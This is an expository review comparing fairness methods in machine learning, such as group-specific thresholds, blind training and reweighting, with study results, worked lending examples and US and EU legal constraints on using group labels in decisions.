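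*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a September 2026 study by Nithin Narla, tested thresholds under these conditions. It used Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education, with up to three types of model in each, all with default settings. The table shows how demographic parity thresholds changed the acceptance gap on test data for the 21 combinations of model and evaluation.

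| Acceptance gap before thresholds | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Four of the five failures in the top row came from COMPAS and Folktables, and very small groups explain them. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The study measured the gap between the highest and lowest group acceptance rates, and a group of one can only have a rate of 0% or 100%. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 test records, thresholds narrowed the gap for every model on both datasets. For gradient boosting, it fell from 0.361 to 0.200 on COMPAS and from 0.302 to 0.078 on Folktables.

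In the fifth failure, thresholds widened the gap from 0.235 to 0.363 for a random forest that predicted students' results. Narla had followed Fairlearn's documented examples and set the thresholds on the same records used to train the model. The forest had memorized those records and was 100% accurate on them, so its scores there were a poor guide to its scores for new students. Setting the thresholds on separate records reduced the gap to 0.007. The same change reduced the gap from 0.253 to 0.037 for a random forest on medical data, turning that failure into a success.

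The student dataset has only 395 records, so the near-perfect 0.007 was partly luck. Setting thresholds on separate records also gave smaller improvements for logistic regression and gradient boosting on the same two datasets, perhaps because each step had fewer records. Using separate records therefore matters most for models that nearly memorize their training data.

The evidence that thresholds harm models that are already nearly fair is weaker. The three increases were from 0.018 to 0.019, from 0.005 to 0.016 and from 0.009 to 0.031. The last two came from one dataset of farm loans, where the groups were types of business, not people.

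Narla also changed the models' goal along with the constraint. The original models aimed for overall accuracy, but the thresholds maximized balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal weight even when defaulters are rare. For gradient boosting on the farm loans, the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. A model that flags only 2% of borrowers leaves little room for a gap between groups, so the new goal alone could have widened the gap. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require an unconstrained model with the same goal, which the study did not include.

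The study doesn't establish a general rule about when thresholds work, because it has a single author, reports one random seed, and uses the same law school data in two of its eight evaluations. It does show that simple thresholds need the same precautions as complex methods. Even without the smallest groups, thresholds designed for exact parity left gaps of 0.16 to 0.20 on COMPAS.

### Small and intersecting groups

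Combining attributes such as race and sex makes groups smaller and their error rates harder to estimate. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested fairness methods from all three stages on groups defined by both race and sex. The study used seven types of model to predict strokes within two years among 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

On synthetic data with known biases, the methods generally reduced the gaps they targeted. On real patient data, only 22.3% of runs with a single method reduced the equalized odds gap, and the gap grew by 0.07 on average. Combining methods reduced the gap in 26.2% of runs but increased it by 0.16 on average. The best combination, reweighting followed by an ensemble trained on balanced samples, reduced a random forest's gap from 0.063 to 0.014 with almost no change in accuracy.

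The test was unusually demanding because its patients came from different states and later years than the training patients. Their stroke rate was 14.8%, compared with 7.1% in the training data, so a method could have worked well on patients like those in the training data and still failed here.

The gaps are also uncertain. The test set had about 350 strokes, and if stroke rates were similar across groups, only about 50 were among Black women. At a true positive rate of 0.3, the margin of error for that group alone would be about 13 percentage points. One unconstrained decision tree had an equalized odds gap of 1.000, the largest possible, which suggests the calculation included at least one tiny group. Souligne and colleagues warn that their measures become harder to interpret as groups shrink.

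Defining groups differently can matter more than choosing a different method. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built training sets in which a misleading clue was more reliable for one group than for another. In their chest X-ray data, whether a patient had a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test data, pacemakers were unrelated to the diagnosis. They repeated this design with handwritten digits, face photographs and online comments, and applied four methods, including resampling and Group DRO.

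A developer who saw different accuracy for men and women would probably balance the data by sex. Across the four datasets, balancing by the equivalent groups made overall performance worse than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments and had no effect in another 4. In the X-ray data, men and women already had equal rates of disease, so balancing by sex left the connection between pacemakers and disease intact. Balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis weakened that connection.

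The table shows accuracy for the equivalents of men and women in all four datasets, averaged over resampling and Group DRO.

| Groups used for mitigation | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Sex, pacemaker and diagnosis | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Alloula and colleagues knew the cause of the bias because they had created it, but a hospital might not know that pacemakers were the problem or have records of who had one. The study didn't test group-specific thresholds, but separate thresholds for men and women would probably not solve the problem. The model would still rely on pacemakers, and thresholds chosen while pacemakers were useful for prediction could be wrong once that changed. Retraining with the right groups therefore has an advantage here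 over adjusting the decisions of a finished model.

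## What if the group label cannot or may not be used for decisions?

Group-specific thresholds require knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Many organizations don't have that information, and others can't legally use it. The reductions method and many other in-processing methods need group labels only for training, and they can produce a group-blind model. This is the best case for complex methods, because it rules out the baseline that has been hardest to beat. But the case is weaker than it looks, because a group-blind model can still rely on other information that predicts the group, and some fairly simple methods are group-blind too.

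### What the law allows

US employment law comes closest to banning group-specific thresholds outright. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race-norming", which graded test-takers only against members of their own race, but the wording also covers lowering the threshold for one race. It is unclear from the statute whether a model's risk score counts as a test.

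Ho and Xiang (2020) conclude in *Affirmative Algorithms* that race-specific cut-offs for loans would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars lenders from basing decisions on race, sex and several other attributes. The regulation that implements the act also generally stops lenders from asking about race or sex, with mortgages as the main exception, so many lenders lack the data they would need to set separate cut-offs.

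Public bodies must also follow the Constitution. In 2003, the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 points out of 150. Lowering group B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 has the same effect as adding 0.1 to every score in B, and Ho and Xiang see no functional difference between the two.

Another part of US law, the doctrine of disparate impact, has long pushed organizations to reduce gaps. Under this doctrine, a practice that treats everyone alike on paper can still be unlawful if it excludes one group much more than another. In an employment case, the worker must first show that a specific practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective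 alternative with a smaller disparity.

The federal government has been withdrawing the disparate-impact doctrine since April 2025, when an executive order told agencies to remove it from their rules and enforcement. In December 2025, the Justice Department dropped it for organizations that receive federal money, although National Law Review notes that data on unequal outcomes can still help prove intentional discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did the same for credit in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects that this reverses 50 years of consistent interpretation. Courts may not accept the change, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

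In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, that its disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026). The commission was already planning to rescind its part of the main guidelines on employment tests. National Law Review reported that the rescission was projected for November 2026 and that the commission had not yet issued a final rule. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't change Title VII or end private lawsuits (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*).

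The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral step intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Taken literally, that would cover a model that doesn't use race to make predictions but was trained to narrow a racial gap.

European law is more open to using group labels to correct bias. EU data protection rules strictly limit the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health. But the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions suit methods that need labels only for training. A threshold rule would need the ethnicity of every future applicant, which the Act doesn't clearly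 allow.

### Should equal scores get equal decisions?

Separate thresholds also face a moral objection. Suppose a lender requires a 60% chance of repayment from applicants in group A but only 40% from those in group B. It rejects someone from A with a 55% chance of repaying and accepts someone from B with a 45% chance. The rejected applicant can fairly complain that the lender considered them the better risk and turned them down because of their group. Even if group B was treated unjustly in the past, the accepted applicant may not have suffered from it, and the rejected applicant may not have benefited.

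Ho and Xiang describe a pension case that was decided on similar reasoning. Women lived about five years longer than men on average, so a pension plan charged them more. The Supreme Court ruled against the plan because even a true generalization about a group isn't enough reason to treat an individual differently.

The objection is stronger against separate cut-offs than against using the group to estimate risk. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company that predicts job performance partly from how many elective computer science courses applicants took. Among majority applicants, those who took more courses tend to perform better. Minority applicants took fewer, partly because they felt alienated as students, and for them the number of courses barely predicts performance. A model without the group label would underrate many of the best minority applicants, so people with equal scores would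 not be equally good at the job. A model that used the label could correct the scores, and the company could still apply one cut-off to everyone.

### Does blind training treat people alike?

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) argues that a blind model trained to close the gap still treats groups differently, even though it applies one rule to everyone and can reach parity. It does so indirectly, and less accurately than a model that uses the group label.

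Their theorem compares a blind rule with group-specific thresholds that accept the same share of each group. Because the acceptance rates match, the thresholds accept some people whom the blind rule rejects, and the blind rule accepts equally many whom the thresholds reject. Let $m$ be the size of each of these sets as a share of all applicants, and let $\bar\eta_{\text{thr}}$ and $\bar\eta_{\text{blind}}$ be their average probabilities of repaying. Then

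$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{thr}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{blind}}=2m\,(\bar\eta_{\text{thr}}-\bar\eta_{\text{blind}})\;\ge\;0.$$

The difference can't be negative because thresholds always accept the people in each group who are most likely to repay. If $m$ is 5% and the two averages are 60% and 40%, the blind rule is two percentage points less accurate. The two rules are equally accurate only if they make the same decisions.

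Lipton and colleagues illustrated this with simulated hiring records for 2,000 people. Men had 11 years of work experience on average and women had 5. The employer hired based only on experience, and an applicant with about ten years had a 50% chance of being hired. Women also had longer hair, which did not affect hiring. Lipton and colleagues then trained a model with Zafar and colleagues' covariance method, which used each person's sex during training but not for decisions.

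The model selected men and women at nearly equal rates by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the employer would previously have hired, and accepted several long-haired men whom the employer would have rejected. With separate thresholds for men and women, the employer would have hired the most experienced people of each sex first.

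The same thing happened with more realistic inputs than hair length. Lipton and colleagues took about 9,000 applications to a master's program in computer science, where men and women had almost equal admission rates, and simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. The other inputs, such as country and research interests, predicted sex only slightly better than chance, but the blind method still relied on them. It changed 43 admissions in the test data to rejections, including those of five women whose records resembled the men's.

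An ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The blind method raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds for men and women did only slightly better at the same accuracy, reaching 78.3%, but they could reach almost 100% by giving up less than one more percentage point of accuracy.

The next table shows results on five public datasets. Each figure is the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's rate, so 100% means the two rates are equal.

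| Dataset and protected group | Ordinary model | Blind method | Thresholds at the blind method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing, married people | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default, women | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition, married people | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition, married people | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The blind method did as well as thresholds on the marketing data, but on two datasets it moved slightly further from parity. On the credit card data, it also reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. These failures don't discredit blind training in general, because the covariance method constrains average distances from the decision boundary instead of acceptance rates, and a better blind method might have done much better. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence than the experiments, although it assumes the thresholds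 use the true probabilities.

If the other inputs reveal everyone's group exactly, a flexible blind model can reproduce group-specific thresholds without being given the group label. Lipton and colleagues also warn that blind training gives developers an incentive to add inputs that predict the group but not the outcome, as hair length did.

For someone who wants equal acceptance rates, this is a strong argument against blind training. Blind training treats people differently because of traits associated with their group, can harm members of the group it is meant to help, and is no more accurate. Its remaining advantages are practical and legal, and even the legal one is uncertain, since Ho and Xiang doubt that courts would approve a race-conscious method that gives up accuracy for no gain in fairness.

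But the theorem doesn't resolve the moral objection, because it takes the acceptance rates as given and doesn't address whether an organization should equalize them. Someone who believes that equal scores deserve equal decisions can reject both methods and accept the gap. The theorem also doesn't help an organization that doesn't know who belongs to which group.

### Estimating the group

An organization that can't use the group label for decisions can still use post-processing if it estimates each person's group. The lender from the earlier examples wouldn't need to, because nobody in A has a score between 0.3 and 0.6. A single threshold of 0.4 therefore gives the same decisions as separate thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4. With real data, the groups' scores overlap, and a rule that doesn't use the group label needs other information.

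Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, train one ordinary model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group. For demographic parity, a person with characteristics $x$ then gets the cut-off

$$t(x)=P(A\mid x)\,t_A+P(B\mid x)\,t_B.$$

If $t_A$ is 0.6 and $t_B$ is 0.4, an applicant with a 75% chance of being in B gets a cut-off of 0.45. An applicant from A with the same characteristics also gets 0.45 instead of 0.6, so a milder version of the hair-length problem remains.

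The problem grows when the clues to group membership are weak. Suppose the estimated chance of being in B only ranges from 40% to 60%. To make the actual cut-offs at the two ends of that range differ by 0.2, the lender would have to set $t_A$ and $t_B$ 1.0 apart. Many decisions would then depend on small, unreliable differences in the estimated chance of being in B.

The method can achieve parity as long as the estimates are right on average among people with the same estimates, even if they don't identify individuals correctly. For example, of the people with a given risk score and a 70% estimated chance of being in B, 70% must really be in B. If the estimated chance matches the actual share for every combination of risk score and estimated chance, the lender can calculate each group's acceptance rate correctly without knowing who is in which group. Xian and Zhao proved that exact fairness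 is possible under this condition.

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, start from an ordinary model's decisions and work out which ones to reverse. If A is the group with the higher acceptance rate and $\eta$ is the probability of repaying, they give each accepted applicant the bias score

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|2\eta-1|}\left[\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(A)}-\frac{P(B\mid x)}{P(B)}\right],$$

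and each rejected applicant the same expression with the opposite sign. The bracket measures how much reversing the decision would narrow the gap, and $|2\eta-1|$ is the expected loss of accuracy. Suppose the groups are equally large and two accepted applicants each have an 80% chance of being in A. One has a 60% chance of repaying and a bias score of 6, while the other has a 90% chance and a score of 1.5. The lender reverses the decisions with the highest scores first, so the applicant with a 60% chance loses the loan first.

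For demographic parity, this leads to the same kind of cut-off as Xian and Zhao's formula. The two methods differ mainly in how they find the settings. Chen, Klochkov and Liu search for them on records with known outcomes and groups, while Xian and Zhao solve a linear program using only the estimates.

### Do these simpler methods still match complex ones?

Xian and Zhao compared their post-processing method with two in-processing methods, reductions and adversarial debiasing, on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, ACSIncome and a set of short biographies used to predict people's jobs. None of the models received the group label when making decisions. In-processing sometimes reached higher accuracy, but in most cases it could not reduce the gaps between groups as much as post-processing. Xian and Zhao attribute this to the difficulty of optimizing accuracy and fairness together. The reductions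 method was also the slowest they tested.

In-processing had more training data in the comparison because post-processing had to set some records aside. On Adult and COMPAS, it had twice as many training records, which may explain part of its accuracy advantage.

Xian and Zhao also compared models with and without the group label. Those with the label were generally more accurate, and post-processing them usually produced smaller gaps between groups.

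Chen, Klochkov and Liu got better results with post-processing. On Adult and COMPAS, their method was more accurate than the covariance method at similar acceptance gaps. They also tested it on six tasks using CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, by predicting three attributes and measuring equalized odds by sex and by age for each. On four tasks, at least one setting of their method was both fairer and more accurate than an in-processing method designed for face images. On the other two, the results were close.

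They also compared their blind method with equalized odds thresholds that used each person's actual group. When predicting attractiveness with sex as the protected attribute, the thresholds were 71.7% accurate with a gap of 3.8 points, and the blind method was 79.3% accurate with a gap of 4.0. In theory, a rule that also uses the group should not do so much worse, so the threshold baseline was probably weak, perhaps because it started from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hiding the group improves accuracy.

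The blind method was less reliable with little data. COMPAS left only 1,056 records for choosing the settings, and gaps on the test data were well above the intended limits. A post-processing method that used each person's race did better on demographic parity on this dataset. It is hard to estimate either reoffending or race accurately from so few records.

An ordinary model combined with a group predictor is competitive with in-processing. It does better when the gap must be very small, but in-processing may be more accurate when a larger gap is acceptable. Cruz and Hardt found that no method beat thresholds when group labels were available, so the result for simple methods is weaker here. The blind methods are also less simple, because they need a second model whose mistakes affect the decisions.

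### Choosing the least unequal of many ordinary models

A team can avoid estimating anyone's group by training many ordinary blind models, discarding the ones that are clearly less accurate, and choosing the remaining model with the smallest gap between groups. The team uses group labels only to measure the gaps. Perrone and Archambeau got competitive results with a similar search.

The search also gives an employer a better defense at the last step of a disparate-impact case, because the employer has already looked for less unequal alternatives. It helps to choose the model before anyone applies, because no one yet has a result to lose. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had unlawfully discriminated by discarding the results of a fire department promotion exam after white candidates did best. Under the stricter view of the Office of Legal Counsel, though, the search could still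 be unlawful even if done in advance, because its purpose is to change the racial balance.

Group-specific thresholds show how much such a search could achieve, even if nobody may use them for decisions. In the lender example, they narrow the acceptance gap by 10 points for each percentage point of accuracy lost. If the lender's scores reflect all the information about repayment in its data, no blind model that gives up one point of accuracy can narrow the gap by more than 10 points. A team with labeled past records can calculate the same limit for its own data and see how close its best blind model comes to it.

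Searching through many models also makes it more likely that a small measured gap is due to chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about 5 points, even though no model was better than the others. The effect is smaller when the team tests all the models on the same people, because the errors are similar. Still, the team should remeasure the chosen model's gap on fresh records.

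Neither Xian and Zhao nor Chen, Klochkov and Liu included this kind of search among their baselines. It is the simplest blind approach and probably the easiest to explain to a court, so leaving it out creates a significant gap in the evidence for complex methods.

### What happens when group labels are wrong?

Some organizations guess people's groups from names, addresses or photographs and treat the guesses as facts. Suppose the lender uses thresholds of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, but records the wrong group for a fifth of the applicants in each. It still accepts 60% of the people in A, but only 54% of those in B, because it holds the people in B whom it recorded as A to the higher threshold, so a fifth of the original gap remains.

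In the lender's own records, the acceptance rate would be 54% for people recorded as A and 60% for people recorded as B, so A would wrongly seem to be the disadvantaged group. If the lender then equalized the recorded rates by rejecting some of the people recorded as B who scored 0.4, it would widen the true gap from 6 points to 12.

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, tested 14 classifiers on data with deliberately corrupted group labels. Two were unconstrained models, seven were conventional fairness methods, three were designed for noisy labels, and two never used group labels. The classifiers predicted public health insurance, employment, law school admission and the readmission of diabetes patients. Ghosh and colleagues changed each person's recorded sex with a probability between 10% and 90%, repeated every test ten times,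 and measured fairness using people's true sex.

Four methods did consistently well. Two were conventional (reweighting and the reductions method), and one was designed for noisy group labels. The fourth, adversarially reweighted learning, uses no group labels and gives more weight in training to types of people whom the model often gets wrong. The other two methods for noisy labels were inaccurate on at least some datasets. Simple reweighting did as well as the methods designed for this problem.

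But this may reflect the tasks more than the reweighting. When the probability of an error is 50%, the recorded sex is pure noise. Reweighting then gives nearly everyone the same weight, so it amounts to ordinary training. If it still produces a small gap, the task needs little correction beyond stopping the model from relying on sex. Even the two unconstrained models had roughly equal error rates on the law school and diabetes data when the labels were correct.

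The fairness measure could also miss unfairness, because differences with opposite signs cancel out. Ghosh and colleagues averaged the differences in true positive rates and false positive rates, keeping the signs. If women had a true positive rate 10 points lower than men's and a false positive rate 10 points higher, the measure would be zero even though the model made both kinds of error at a higher rate for women.

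Post-processing performed poorly in the study. Reject option classification had large gaps on every dataset at every noise level, and calibrated equalized odds gave erratic results. Both methods use the recorded group to make decisions. The study didn't include ordinary group-specific thresholds, so it doesn't show how noise affects them.

### When an organization can change only the outputs

Sometimes an organization is allowed to use group labels but can't retrain the model because a vendor controls it. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines a public college in Ontario that buys software to predict which new students will complete their programs. Advisers contact students who are predicted to fail. Canadian rules allow the college to use demographic data to promote equity.

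McConvey and colleagues couldn't experiment on the vendor's system, so they trained their own gradient boosting model on the college's records of 168,550 students. They couldn't check whether its predictions matched those of the vendor's system. They treated their model as a black box and tried six ways to adjust its predictions. The table shows some of the results for 42,138 test students.

| Method | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed |
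|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 75.6% | 91.6% |
| Single adjusted threshold | 79.4% | 91.6% |
| Reject option classification | 71.3% | 92.1% |
| Bias mitigation post-processing | 75.6% | 95.6% |
| Group thresholds with a 50% target | 47.0% | 43.6% |

Reject option classification and bias mitigation post-processing both widened the gap. McConvey and colleagues had set them to favor the smaller group, international students, although the model already predicted success for that group at a higher rate. When they set reject option classification to favor the group with the lower rate instead, the gap fell from about 16 points to 8.6. With the same change, bias mitigation post-processing had no effect.

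Group-specific thresholds nearly closed the gap, but they flagged more than half of all students for help, and the college's advisers can handle only roughly 8% to 25%. The excess follows from McConvey and colleagues' choice of a 50% target, though they present it as a limit of adjusting outputs. Without any adjustment, the model predicted success for about 82% of all students. Thresholds with an 82% target would have given both groups the same rate of predicted success without adding to the advisers' work, and the college would have needed only the vendor's scores and each student's status.

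Another adjustment improved a fairness measure but left students worse off. McConvey and colleagues adapted the bias score method to give successful men and women the same chance of a correct prediction, and the adapted method did so by predicting success for almost everyone. The share of struggling students whom the model missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. Their version guessed each student's gender from the risk score alone, so it is a poor test of the original method, which uses all of a person's characteristics.

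Equal prediction rates may also be the wrong goal for this college. The published figures imply that about 34% of domestic students and 16% of international students didn't complete their programs, so equal rates would take advisers' time away from the group with more struggling students. But the unadjusted model missed 56% of the international students who went on to struggle and 44% of the domestic students who did. The college could instead use separate thresholds to equalize these miss rates, again without access to the vendor's model.

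## Is the trade-off real, and is accuracy measured against the right labels?

Like the college in Ontario, many public programs can help only a fraction of the people who need help. In such programs, closing a gap between groups may barely reduce accuracy, which leaves complex methods little to improve on. A more basic problem is that the accuracy figures in these comparisons are based on records that may contain the effects of past discrimination.

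### How much accuracy is at stake?

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four problems in which an organization has to decide whom or what to help first. Three came from their work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom supplies.

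| Problem | What the model predicts | Places available | Share with the outcome | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 people | 12% | Racial and ethnic groups |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Violation within a year | 500 properties | 43% | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| School dropout, El Salvador | Student not returning next year | 10,000 students | 25% | Students too old for their grade and others |
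| School crowdfunding, US | Project not fully funded in four months | 1,000 projects | 24% | Poorer schools and others |

They measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that had the outcome. For fairness, they compared true positive rates across groups, so that people in need would have the same chance of help in each group. They took an ordinary model's scores and set a separate threshold for each group to equalize those rates while keeping the total number of places fixed. They set the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on a later one, as a real program would have to.

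Without the adjustment, the gaps were large. In the mental health problem, the true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others. Every ordinary model examined for that problem had a substantial gap, so picking the fairest one would not have been enough. Adjusting the thresholds greatly reduced the gaps in all four problems and changed precision by less than one percentage point, or fewer than five people on a list of 500. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but with only 5 to 10 test periods per problem, their small size is better evidence than the significance tests.

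The loss can be small because the adjustment swaps people with similar scores. Suppose the lender from the earlier examples can make only 60 loans. It accepts everyone with a score of 0.9, which gives a true positive rate of 60% in A and 45% in B. Replacing five people from A with five from B who scored 0.6 makes both rates 52.5% and lowers precision from 90% to 87.5%. If the next-best people in B had scored 0.88, the same swaps would have lowered precision by less than 0.2 percentage points. Real scores usually have no large jumps, so the next person on the list is often nearly as good a choice.

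Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses when a program selects more people, or when the model predicts much less well for one group. In the mental health problem, precision held up at every list length they tried. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a substantial loss from equalizing detention rates, and Jiang and Dobriban found one from meeting four fairness criteria at once. Rodolfa and colleagues found a negligible loss when they equalized true positive rates in programs with few places, and this result may not hold for loans or bail.

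Where the trade-off is negligible, the case for complex methods is weaker, because there is hardly any lost precision for them to recover. The two more complex approaches that Rodolfa and colleagues tried also did no better than thresholds. One used a different model for each group. It was no more precise than thresholds and was less reliable at closing the gap for Hispanic people, who were about 11% of the population. With so few people, the model that looked best for them had often done well by chance.

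The other was a version of the covariance method by Zafar and colleagues, designed to equalize across groups how often a model misses people in need. Selecting the 500 people with the highest scores from this model balanced the groups no better than selecting them with an ordinary model. The method enforces its constraint at its own decision boundary, and the 500th person on the list may be far from that boundary.

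### When the records are wrong

Accuracy in these experiments means agreement with recorded labels. If a biased hiring manager produced the labels, a model that copies the manager's bias will look accurate. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) complained that researchers cite such bias as a reason to design fair methods and then ignore it when testing those methods. They also pointed out that if two groups are equally qualified, a model that accepts them at different rates must make mistakes in at least one group. Closing the gap could then make the model more accurate.

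Testing this requires the correct labels, which real datasets rarely have, so Wick and colleagues simulated them. They generated some data from scratch. They also treated the labels in the COMPAS records as correct, removed records until the groups had equal rates, and added bias. They then trained an ordinary model and three fairness methods on the biased labels.

The fairer models sometimes did worse than the ordinary one when measured against the biased labels, but they did better against the original labels, and their advantage grew as the bias increased.

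This result depends on the groups having equal true rates. When Wick and colleagues kept the unequal rates in COMPAS, fairness at first reduced accuracy, and it helped only after they added a lot of bias. They admit that their argument can look circular, because they assume that the truth is fair and then find that fairness brings a model closer to the truth. They reply that a random classifier is also fair, so fairness alone doesn't make a model accurate. In its review, NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published their paper, *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), praised the ideas but called the experiments lacking.

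### Which constraint recovers the right rule?

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that a fairness constraint can lead a model trained on biased records to the best rule. Suppose a lender has 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B. Half of each group have a clean credit record. Of these, 80% repay, compared with 20% of everyone else. The best rule is to accept only applicants with a clean record, which is right 80% of the time.

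Now suppose the data wrongly list half of B's repayers as defaulters. Of the 100 people in B with clean credit records, 80 repaid, but only 40 are listed as repayers. An unconstrained model that uses the group label therefore rejects everyone in B.

| Rule | Accuracy on the faulty records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained: reject everyone in B | 79% | 74% |
| Accept clean credit records in both groups | 77% | 80% |

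A benchmark based on these records would report that the second rule loses two points of accuracy, when it really gains six.

Requiring equal opportunity leads the lender to the second rule. On the faulty records, that rule has a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, because the mistakes affected the same share of repayers with and without clean credit. If the lender rejected everyone in B, the true positive rate there would be zero, so it would have to reject everyone in A too, and its accuracy on the records would fall to 55%.

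The theorem assumes unlimited data, and that the best rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both. Let $r$ be B's share of all applicants, $\eta$ the share of people for whom the best rule is wrong, and $\nu$ the share of B's repayers who are mislabeled. If mislabeling is the only problem, equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu)-\eta\big]>0.$$

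This condition ensures that the best rule looks more accurate on the records than rejecting everyone. In the example, $r$ and $\eta$ are 0.2 and $\nu$ is 0.5, so the left side is 0.44. If B is at most a third of applicants and $\eta$ is below a quarter, the condition holds however many of B's repayers are mislabeled. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to other kinds of data if the most accurate classifier is fair and meets a robustness condition.

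The right constraint depends on what went wrong with the data. Suppose that instead of mislabeling B's repayers, the lender lost the records of four out of five of them. The table shows how the best rule looks in each case.

| Rate under the best rule | A | B, half of repayers mislabeled | B, four in five repayers missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
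| False positive rate | 20% | 40% | 20% |

Equalized odds excludes the best rule when labels are wrong, and demographic parity excludes it when records are missing. Only equal opportunity works in both cases. Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity also fails with wrong labels, but the best rule satisfies demographic parity here.

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to be fair?* that wrong labels don't change which applicants are in the data, so they don't change a rule's acceptance rates. Missing records do change those rates, so a model that enforces parity on the remaining records can overshoot. In simulations by Wick and colleagues, a training penalty and reweighting both overshot and favored the protected group. Their third method avoided the problem by measuring acceptance rates on extra records that were representative but unlabeled.

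These corrections don't need a complex method. Favier and colleagues showed that if the bias depends only on a person's group and true label, it can be undone by choosing a threshold for each group. In the mislabeling example, a model trained on the faulty records gives people in B a score of 0.4 if they have clean credit and 0.1 if they don't, so any threshold between those scores gives the best rule. Fish and colleagues' test of resilience to random bias works the same way. A lender could also use extra unlabeled records to set the thresholds, since acceptance rates can be calculated without knowing outcomes, but Wick and colleagues didn't test this.

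An ordinary model without the group label would do just as well in this example. Across both groups, 72% of people with clean credit are recorded as repayers, so the model would accept all of them. This works because clean credit means the same thing in both groups. The theorem also covers cases where the two groups need different rules.

The right thresholds are harder to determine. In one of the small datasets that Favier and colleagues constructed, 56% of men and 44% of women have a positive label. Even if the true rates are equal and wrong labels are the only problem, the shared true rate could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. To narrow that range, the lender needs outside evidence about how errors got into the records, because more data of the same kind or a more sophisticated algorithm would not help.

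Thresholds fail if the mistakes are concentrated on certain people. Suppose the records mislabel 70 of the 80 repayers in B who have clean credit, and nobody else. People in B with clean credit then seem 10% likely to repay, and the rest seem 20% likely, so no minimum score selects the right people. An equal opportunity constraint during training would fail too. It would exclude the best rule, which has a true positive rate of 33% in B and 80% in A on these records.

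### Tests with two sets of labels

*A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) introduces a real dataset of high school students with both biased and fairer labels. The fairer labels record how the students actually did, and the biased ones are people's guesses of how each student would do, which were biased against men.

In ABCFair, Defrance and colleagues trained ten fairness methods on the guesses in this dataset and tested them against both sets of labels. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the students' actual results. The methods with the best trade-offs on the guesses did worse on the actual results.

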